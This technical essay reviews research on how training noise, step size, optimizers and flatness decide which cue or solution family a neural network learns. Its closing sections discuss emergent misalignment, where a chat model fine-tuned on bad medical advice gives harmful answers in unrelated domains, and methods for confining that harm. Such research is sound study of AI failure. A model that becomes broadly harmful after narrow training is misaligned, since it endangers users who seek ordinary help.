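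They compared the endpoints by their mistakes, which don't depend on how the neurons are ordered. For each pair of endpoints, they divided the number of test images that both networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If one network misclassifies 150 images and the other 160, with 120 in common, the similarity is 120/190, or about 0.63.

Copies from early checkpoints could end up making quite different mistakes, but from some checkpoint onwards, all the copies made nearly the same ones. Yang and colleagues call this point the freezing time. In most settings it came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. The drift theorems describe motion after the network has fitted its data, so by this measure the choice of valley was usually over by the time the theorems apply.

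Later checkpoints led to flatter endpoints with lower test loss until the freezing time, on average over 20 runs. After that, flatness and test loss changed much less. Flatness was defined as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

Yang and colleagues then varied the noise, using step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500 images, with 20 runs per setting. More noise delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. It also spread the endpoints further apart and made them flatter on average. All 20 runs in a setting started from the same parameters, so the random choice of minibatches alone separated the runs.

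The task was small, and test accuracy hardly differed between settings. The best of the 20 runs improved with more noise, which was the main sign of better generalization. Some of the flattening during the noiseless phase came from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues argue that this affects all copies similarly and so can't explain why later checkpoints gave flatter endpoints.

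They didn't test which cues the networks used, and mistakes on test images can't reveal this when the cues always agree in those images. They found loss barriers along interpolation paths between endpoints, but curved low-loss paths may still connect those endpoints.

### A model with two valleys

Yang and colleagues also built a two-dimensional model to explain why more noise leads to flatter endpoints. One coordinate measures progress in training. As it increases, a single valley splits into two equally deep ones, one flatter than the other. Both valleys keep getting flatter, while the ridge between them rises.

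The noise across each valley is proportional to the valley's curvature c, so the flatter valley has a lower effective temperature. If the ridge is h above the valley floors and Δ is the overall noise level, a run leaves a valley at a rate of roughly

exp(−h/(Δc)).

Suppose the flat valley has curvature 1, the sharp valley has curvature 2, the ridge is 0.4 high and Δ is 0.1. Runs then leave the flat valley at a rate of exp(−4) and the sharp one at exp(−2). Ignoring constant factors, there will be about seven times as many runs in the flat valley as in the sharp one once equal numbers cross in each direction.

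At any fixed stage of training, more noise weakens this preference. Doubling Δ in the example reduces the ratio from about 7.4 to 2.7. But more noise also keeps runs moving between the valleys for longer, until the ridge is higher and the preference is stronger. In the model, this delay has the larger effect. When the curvatures differ by a factor of 2, the approximate formula implies that four times as much noise doubles the final ratio of flat to sharp outcomes. In simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, half starting on each side, more noise also led to later freezing and more runs in the flat valley.

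This differs from both the drift theorems and the long-run distributions. The noise helps determine which valley a run settles in, but only while the ridge is low, and runs freeze long before they could reach equilibrium. The result depends on how the ridge and the curvatures change during training, and the model assumes these changes rather than deriving them from a network.

### Runs that share a beginning

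Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues had already used a different method to measure when a run's family of solutions is fixed, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random image distortions. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between the finished copies' weights, they counted the network as stable from step k.

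When the copies separated at the very start, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. Copies that shared a short first phase ended up linearly connected:

| Network | Data set | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
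| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures use test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any point tested.

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, restarting the step-size schedule. The results were almost identical, so the early phase itself must have changed the networks.

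The LeNet result seems to conflict with the separate valleys that Yang and colleagues found on MNIST. Differences in network and optimizer may explain some of this, since Frankle and colleagues trained LeNet with Adam. They also measured classification error, which can stay low even where the loss rises.

**One changed weight.** In these experiments, the copies receive different noise for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a single early disturbance by copying a network, changing one copy slightly, and then training both on the same minibatches.

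For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a linear barrier between the finished networks. The same small disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were higher, which suggests that the runs had learned different functions and not just different arrangements of the same neurons.

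Larger batches, a slower initial increase in step size, and a wider, shallower network made training less sensitive. Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Even combining a wide network with a slower initial increase in step size didn't remove the sensitivity at initialization.

Pretrained networks are usually far more stable, but more pretraining doesn't always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two language tasks, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining, 2 million steps. This fits with the clusters that seemed to trap BERT runs during fine-tuning.

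Both experiments show when a run becomes committed to a linearly connected region, but not when it settles on a cue, because a network can still change its cue within such a region. In the model with output a·c + b·s, for example, the perfect fits form a straight line, and the cue changes along it.

Linear connection may also be too weak a test of whether two runs will develop in the same way, because Di Carlo and colleagues still measured a rise in curvature between such copies after the rise in loss had disappeared.

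### When the step size rules out a family

A large step size η can make a minimum unstable, whatever its loss. In a direction with curvature h, a full-batch gradient step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. Full-batch gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η.

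A step size rules out a whole family only if it makes even the flattest member unstable. The ellipse has one steep direction, with curvature 4(1 + s), where s is the strong cue's share of the output. At a step size of η = 0.3, the curvature limit for stability is 6.67, which rules out solutions with s above ⅔. Solutions with s between ½ and ⅔ are still stable, and they also follow the strong cue when the cues disagree. Ruling out all solutions that follow the strong cue requires a step size of at least ⅓. At a step size of ½ or above, no solution on the ellipse is stable.

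The window of step sizes can be even narrower for disconnected families. In the three-parameter model, the largest curvature can be as low as about 4.52 in the cue-1 family and 5.13 in the cue-2 family. Only step sizes between about 0.39 and 0.44 make every cue-2 solution unstable while leaving some cue-1 solutions stable. At η = 0.3, the cue-2 solution with r = 1 is unstable because its largest curvature is 9.1, but flatter cue-2 solutions with the same outputs are stable. Finding that one trained network is too sharp therefore doesn't show that training can't reach its family.

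**Minibatches make the limit stricter.** Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, derive a limit for SGD with squared loss. Near a perfect fit, minibatch noise grows with the loss and points mainly in the steep directions. They show that, in a linear approximation around the minimum, each step multiplies the expected loss by at least

q = η²μ₀‖H‖²/B.

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures. The number μ₀ is a lower bound on how strongly the noise aligns with the steep directions. If q is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially, so a stable minimum must satisfy

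‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀).

Suppose 100 directions each have curvature 10, with η = 0.1, B = 25 and μ₀ = 1. Full-batch training is stable, because its limit on the largest curvature is 20. For SGD, ‖H‖ is 100 and the limit is 50, so the minimum is unstable. The factor q is 4, so the expected loss grows from one millionth to 1 in about ten steps.

This time depends only on the logarithm of the loss the run has to reach, unlike a crossing time under the Eyring–Kramers law. Wu and colleagues saw this rapid escape in several small networks. They found a sharp minimum with full-batch training, then switched to SGD with the same step size, and the run reached high loss within ten steps.

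The analysis shows that SGD will leave a minimum but not where it will go next. SGD might move to a solution that uses another cue, or to a flatter solution that uses the same cue.

The step size η also affects training long before a run reaches a minimum. Full-batch training holds the largest curvature near 2/η. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found a similar pattern for SGD in what they call batch sharpness, the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient.

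Batch sharpness settled near 2/η for all the batch sizes tested, while the largest curvature of the full loss settled lower, especially with small batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports less clear-cut numbers for batches of 100 images. Batch sharpness reached about 183 where 2/η was 200, and the largest curvature of the full loss was about 200, compared with 208 in training without minibatch noise.

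A large step size therefore steers a run away from sharp regions while it is still learning. Andreyev and Beneventano also changed the step size or batch size during training. When batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, increasing the step size or reducing the batch size made the loss surge before training settled again. Such a surge could move a network to another family, but they didn't test which cues the networks used.

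### How the optimizer changes the first choice

The most direct evidence on the choice of cue comes from Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a different place for each digit, so that the digit's shape and the pixel's position both predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel was in the place assigned to a different digit.

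With the same training data, the SGD network ended up relying more on the digit, and the Muon network more on the pixel. The SGD network's reliance on the digit stabilized in a longer run of 100 epochs, so it didn't seem to be temporary.

The explanation comes from linear networks, where gradient descent starting from small weights learns features one at a time, strongest first. Muon rescales each update so that it has roughly the same strength in every direction it covers. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same speed, so it doesn't need to learn strong features before weak ones.

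The same change of rule makes a large difference on the ellipse. Because u and v are single numbers, equalizing their updates leaves only the signs of those updates, so both parameters grow at the same speed. Starting from u = v = 0.01, the run reaches the ellipse at u = v ≈ 0.577, where s = ⅔. Gradient flow from the same point gives s ≈ 0.993.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam without its running averages also follows this sign rule. The point s = ⅔ is also where Adam's measure of sharpness peaks on the ellipse. If Adam followed the sign rule until it reached the ellipse, a slightly larger initial u would put the run on the strong cue's side of the peak, and a slightly larger initial v would put it on the weak cue's side. Drift under label noise would then amplify that difference into a choice between the two cues.

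**No optimizer always makes networks rely on the intended cue.** Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on the others. After they swapped the patch colours, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD, so in this task the networks trained with SGD relied more on patch colour. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also reports systematic differences between Muon, Adam and SGD, in Muon's favour.

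The strength of the cues explains at least part of the disagreement. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD went from recognizing the digit better than Muon to recognizing it worse. An optimizer that learns the strongest cue first does well only if that cue is the intended one rather than a proxy such as the pixel.

In the same experiment, the SGD network relied almost entirely on the digit at first, and the pixel gained influence later. This shift happened even though a linear classifier could read both cues from the last hidden layer throughout training. It is therefore risky to infer from an early checkpoint which cue the final network will rely on.

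### Learning rate and training data

Larger step sizes can reduce reliance on a proxy, but the best-supported mechanism works only when the cues disagree in some training examples. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found this reduction across several architectures, data sets and optimizers. In their artificial data sets, the proxy pointed to the wrong label in 2.5% to 10% of training examples.

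They propose that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly. A network that relies on the proxy is then confidently wrong on the conflicting examples. Under cross-entropy with two classes, an output of 2 in favour of the proxy's label gives a loss of 0.13 when the proxy is right and 2.13 when it is wrong, a ratio of about 17. Doubling the output raises the ratio to about 220, so the rare conflicting examples dominate the gradient and push the network away from the proxy. This mechanism can't operate if both cues predict every training label, because there are then no conflicting examples.

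The amount of data matters for a similar reason. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it leaves unexplained. With more data, a complex rule can give the shorter combined description if it explains labels that a simple shortcut gets wrong. The paper's experiments on partly artificial data followed the predicted sequence of features. When two cues each predict all labels perfectly, more examples of the same kind give the complex cue no advantage, so the theory favours the simpler cue at any data set size.

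The order of the data can also affect which features a network uses. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) describes a digit classifier trained twice, with the data in a different order each time. To tell 2 from 7, one run first relied on a corner on the right of the 7, and the other on a spot near the top of the image. With only two runs, the comparison can't show how often data order changes the result.

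### Before and after drift begins

Initialization, cue strength, data order, step size and optimizer can all influence which solution a run reaches before drift begins. In the models, initialization appears to matter mainly by determining where a run lands. Cue strength, step size and optimizer also help determine the direction or speed of drift. On the ellipse, greater strength lets a cue determine the early solution but also makes that solution sharper, so drift reverses the early choice. If a rise in sharpness or a gap separates the families, the early choice can last for the rest of training.

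Existing work measures when the region is chosen and when the cue is chosen in separate experiments. One could measure both in the same experiment by training on the digits with added pixels, training copies from many checkpoints onward without noise, and testing each finished copy on images where the digit and the pixel indicate different labels. If the cue the copies rely on stopped changing later than their ordinary test mistakes did, the freezing time would underestimate how long the choice of cue can still change.

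## Would a preference for flat solutions select the intended cue?

The drift theorems don't show that training finds the flattest solution across all families. Even if it did, the cue it used would depend on the model. Cue 1 is twice as strong as cue 2 in both the ellipse and the three-parameter model, but the flattest solution uses the weak cue on the ellipse and the strong cue in the three-parameter model. Neither calculation depends on which cue the designers intended. There are serious arguments that a preference for flat solutions might still be a good guide in real networks.

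### The case for flat solutions

At a flat minimum, one can round the parameters coarsely without raising the loss much, so a short description is enough to specify the network. Networks with short descriptions tend to follow simple rules, and simple rules tend to generalize. Small changes to the parameters also shift the boundaries between classes, so if the loss stays low, the boundaries must be some distance from the training examples. New examples close to the old ones should then get the right label too.

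Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, review both arguments and report experiments that partly support them. To estimate the volume around a trained network in which the training loss stays low, they moved in 500 random directions until the loss crossed a limit. On a fixed training set, SAM and small batches led to larger volumes and better test accuracy.

They also produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. The resulting networks fit the original examples but generalized badly, and they had much smaller volumes when measured on the original data alone. About 3% of wrong labels was enough to make a noticeable difference.

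Flatness can therefore help rule out networks that have memorized nonsense. Choosing between cues is a different problem, because a colour network and a shape network can both follow simple rules and do well on ordinary test images.

### Which member of a family to compare

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α divides the second derivatives within the earlier layer by α² and multiplies those within the later layer by α². The right choice of α can therefore make the largest curvature arbitrarily high at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. In deeper networks, the same method can raise many curvatures at once.

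The family that relies on the intended cue and the family that relies on a proxy therefore both contain arbitrarily sharp networks. Total volume can't distinguish them either. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only points reachable from the network in a straight line.

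One can still compare the flattest members of each family, which have sharpnesses of 4.90 and 6 in the three-parameter model. Comparing other members can mislead. For example, the cue-1 solution with r = 3 has a sharpness of about 54, even though it belongs to the flatter family.

Even this ranking depends on how the parameters describe the functions. Dinh and colleagues point out that changing the parameters can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one, or a flat one into a sharp one. In the one-parameter unit, the curvature was 4 for the strong cue (w = ½) and 1 for the weak cue (w = −1). If we set w = 1 − e^(−z) and train z instead of w, the unit can still represent both solutions, but the curvature becomes 1 for the strong cue and 4 for the weak one. Each family has only one member here, so choosing a different member can't undo the reversal.

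### When a useless solution is among the flattest

One can also fix the architecture and ask whether its flattest solutions generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked this about two-layer ReLU networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

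They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM on one example at a time. For small steps, this method favours a small trace, just as label noise does. The answer depended on details of the architecture:

| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did training with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | yes | yes |
| Bias | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
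| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

A bias is a trainable constant that each neuron adds to its input. Batch normalization divides each neuron's activity by its typical size over the training examples, while layer normalization rescales the whole layer's activity separately for each example.

A network with a bias can memorize the training set by using one neuron per example, each switching on only for its own example. On a new input, all the neurons can stay off, so the output is zero. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, such a network classifies only 100 of about a billion possible inputs correctly. An equally sharp network with four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two values, classifies every input correctly.

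Both networks can have the lowest possible sharpness. On each training example, exactly one neuron is active in either network. Call its activity a and its output weight c. A perfect fit requires |ca| = 1, and the squared slopes of the output with respect to all parameters add up to

a² + c²(d + 1) = a² + (d + 1)/a².

Here d + 1 is the squared length of the input, counting the bias as one extra input of 1. The sum is smallest when a² = √(d + 1) and equals 2√(d + 1) there, or about 11.1 for d = 30. Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect fit can have a lower value. At a perfect fit, the trace depends only on the output's slopes at the training examples, so it is the same whether a neuron is used for one example or twenty-five.

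Without a bias, a neuron switches on for about half of all possible inputs, so with enough training examples it can't switch on for only one of them. Wen and colleagues prove that in this case all the flattest solutions generalize, provided the number of examples exceeds d by a logarithmic factor.

The proof for simplified batch normalization requires a special training set, but SAM found an interpretable solution without one. The first-layer weights for the two relevant inputs had norms of about 42.5 each, compared with at most 5.7 for any irrelevant input.

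In the network with a bias, SAM reached a much flatter solution than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalization, the flattest solutions again include both memorizing and generalizing ones, yet SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly.

Sharpness alone can't explain which of two equally flat solutions training finds. Some other effect of SAM or the architecture must contribute, but Wen and colleagues don't identify it. Their experiment compares solutions that memorize with solutions that learn the rule, but solutions that rely on different cues could also be equally flat.

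### Noise that favours sharper solutions

In a solvable model by Xu and colleagues, SGD can favour a sharper solution when some outputs have noisier labels than others. At a perfect fit, the trace is the sum of the squared slopes of all outputs, weighted equally. The size of the gradient noise also depends on these slopes, but outputs with noisier labels count for more. SGD tends to reduce the gradient noise, so it may make the slopes gentler on a noisy output even if they become steeper on a clean one.

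Suppose the squared slopes of two outputs average 3 and 3 for a colour solution, and 1 and 6 for a shape solution. The colour solution is flatter, with a total of 6 compared with 7. If the label noise has variance 4 on the first output and 1 on the second, the gradient noise is 15 for the colour solution and 10 for the shape solution. SGD would then favour the shape solution even though it is sharper, and shape would be the proxy if the designers intended colour.

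Xu and colleagues give an exact formula for the final sharpness of a deep linear network. For a two-layer network whose two outputs should copy two independent inputs of variance 1, the flattest solution has a trace of 8. If the noise in one output is ten times as large as in the other, the solution that SGD favours has a trace of about 18.7. With a hundredfold difference, the trace is about 146.

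This final value doesn't depend on the initial parameters, so a run that starts flatter becomes sharper, and one that starts sharper becomes flatter. A rise or fall in sharpness during training therefore doesn't show which kind of solution SGD favours.

**Tests on nonlinear networks.** Xu and colleagues trained small student networks to imitate larger, fixed teacher networks, with Gaussian noise added to the teacher's outputs. They used three architectures:

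- **MLP:** a ReLU network with 4 hidden neurons, imitating one with 100.
- **RNN:** a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, with 4 hidden units against the teacher's 100.
- **Transformer:** one attention layer with two heads followed by an MLP, again with 4 hidden neurons against 100.

In one transformer test, the noise was 100 times as large on one output as on the others. All three architectures ended at sharper solutions under uneven noise than under even noise, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The difference grew with the imbalance and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to runs that hadn't fully converged. They saw the same effect in a ReLU network trained on MNIST with noisier labels for five of the ten digits.

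Switching a linear network from SGD to full-batch training stopped the sharpening, which suggests that minibatch noise caused it. The theory covers only small step sizes and doesn't describe how quickly a run reaches the favoured solution.

Xu and colleagues suggest that language models may have especially uneven noise, because common function words such as "the" are far easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their experiments don't test whether uneven noise affects the choice of cue. In the linear model with these inputs, all perfect fits compute the same function, and they measured only sharpness in the other networks.

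### Flatness and new kinds of data

Which cue a model uses matters most when new data differ from the training data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether flatter solutions generalize better to such data. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight is changed in proportion to its size. Rescaling the layers doesn't change this measure, so Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it.

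They compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't identify the best models on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On drawings, other renditions and unusually difficult photographs, the flatter models consistently made more errors.

The step size probably explains much of this pattern. Large steps led to flatter solutions, but they also changed the pretrained features more, and the original features worked better on unfamiliar images. Sharpness was no better at predicting which strategy BERT models used, consistent with the earlier BERT results.

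Andriushchenko and colleagues did find that, among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the same data augmentation, flatter networks clearly had lower test error. The relationship didn't hold across networks trained with different augmentation, and vision transformers didn't show it even when the augmentation was the same.

**Better solutions can be sharper.** In small-data experiments that come closer to a choice between rules, Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST images and others on all 60,000. They then measured the flatness of both kinds using only the 60 images. Both kinds fit those images, so they are rival solutions on this small training set. The networks trained on 60 images were flatter but reached only about 68% test accuracy, against about 98% for the others.

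The wrongly labelled data had also led to sharp solutions, but those generalized badly. So most sharp solutions may be bad, even though the best ones are also sharp. Choosing the flattest fit to the 60 images would therefore exclude the best networks along with the worst.

More data changes which solutions are flattest. In the loss landscape for the full training set, the networks trained on 60 images no longer fit the data, and the solutions that generalize well are the flattest of those measured. Adding more images in which colour and shape agree wouldn't have this effect.

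Fan and colleagues, who measured the volume around one network at a time, also saw it shrink steadily during grokking on arithmetic modulo 97. This needn't conflict with the large total volume that Zhang, Shang and colleagues found for generalizing solutions, because many small regions can add up to a large total.

A good solution can be sharp when the correct rule needs a precisely placed boundary. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that tighter boundaries between classes can increase sharpness even when a network generalizes perfectly. In larger experiments, networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, and sometimes generalized better.

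**SAM may help for reasons other than flatness.** Its success with harder cues is some of the best evidence for training methods that seek flat minima, but Springer and colleagues reproduced that success without seeking flatness. They built a task with an easy cue, which a straight line could separate, and a hard one, arranged in two spirals. SGD learned the hard cue poorly, while a simplified version of SAM learned it well. They then changed SGD to give more weight to examples that the hard cue fitted poorly and to take larger effective steps on the hard cue. Together, these changes matched the full benefit of the simplified SAM.

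### Narrow and general harm in language models

Researchers have compared two competing solutions directly in a language model. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers in one domain can make it harmful in many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A narrow solution, which gives harmful answers only in the training domain, would fit the same data. Most people would expect the narrow solution, and it does less damage.

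In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied why training usually finds the general solution. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Adding good advice from other domains to the training data didn't produce the narrow solution. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 prevented the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

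The successful method penalized KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty grew as the fine-tuned model's predictions on non-medical examples moved away from the original model's. With it, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The penalty had to be strong, because with a weaker one some models gave no misaligned answers to the usual general test questions at first, but did so once Soligo and colleagues scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form, so the researchers used only narrow models that passed this scaling test.

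**Efficiency and stability.** They compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied to layer 24. One trained a steering vector, which is added to the layer's internal activity. The other two trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 1 and rank 32, which add the product of two much smaller matrices to a weight matrix.

*Efficiency* here means reaching a low loss with a small change in the parameters. To measure this, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

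To measure stability, they replaced each learned vector or matrix x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x and ε sets the noise level. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as the noise increased, in all three kinds of fine-tuning.

When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to the general solution. Training from a general solution eventually produced a narrow one, but only with the penalty.

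The general solution, a model that is harmful everywhere, fits the medical data better than a narrow model that is harmful only about medicine. In the discussion under the post, a member of the team suggests this is because the narrow model has to recognize medical questions and incurs a high loss when it misidentifies one.

Suppose a general model always gives the harmful training answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of about 0.11. A narrow model gives that answer 0.95 on 98% of questions, but misclassifies the other 2% as non-medical and gives the harmful answer only 0.01 on those. The narrow model has a lower loss on 98% of questions but a higher average loss, about 0.14. It is still a hypothesis that real models differ in this way.

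A separate experiment also suggests that the narrow solution has a higher training loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports results for 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain, and none combined better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss.

There may also be more than one general solution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 fine-tuning data sets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers strongly affected how easily models appeared to recover from misalignment. A single misalignment score therefore can't show that two runs reached the same family of solutions.

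### Drift or a change of family?

When the model returns to the general solution, it changes family in terms of behaviour, because its answers outside medicine change while it still fits the medical data. The general solution has a lower training loss here, so ordinary gradient descent could favour it even without noise. The return is therefore not drift as the theorems describe it, which is motion between points with equal training loss.

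Soligo and colleagues don't report the loss along a path between the narrow and general solutions, so the geometry between them is unclear. With the penalty removed, the narrow solution may lie on a slope that leads straight down to the general one, or behind a small barrier that training noise can cross.

The stability test can also rank solutions differently from the trace, as the ellipse shows. The trace is 4 at the weak cue and 8 at the strong cue, so the weak cue is flatter by that measure. In the stability test with ε = 0.5 and noise as large as the parameters, the output changes from 1 to 0.875 at the strong cue, raising the loss to about 0.008. At the weak cue, the output changes to 1.25 and the loss rises to about 0.031, so the strong cue is more stable. The strong cue is also more efficient, because it fits the label with smaller parameters. Drift under label noise would still move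 the network to the weak cue.

So the general solution's greater efficiency and stability don't show that drift would favour it. Testing this would require comparing the trace of narrow and general solutions at the same training loss, under the kind of noise used in training.
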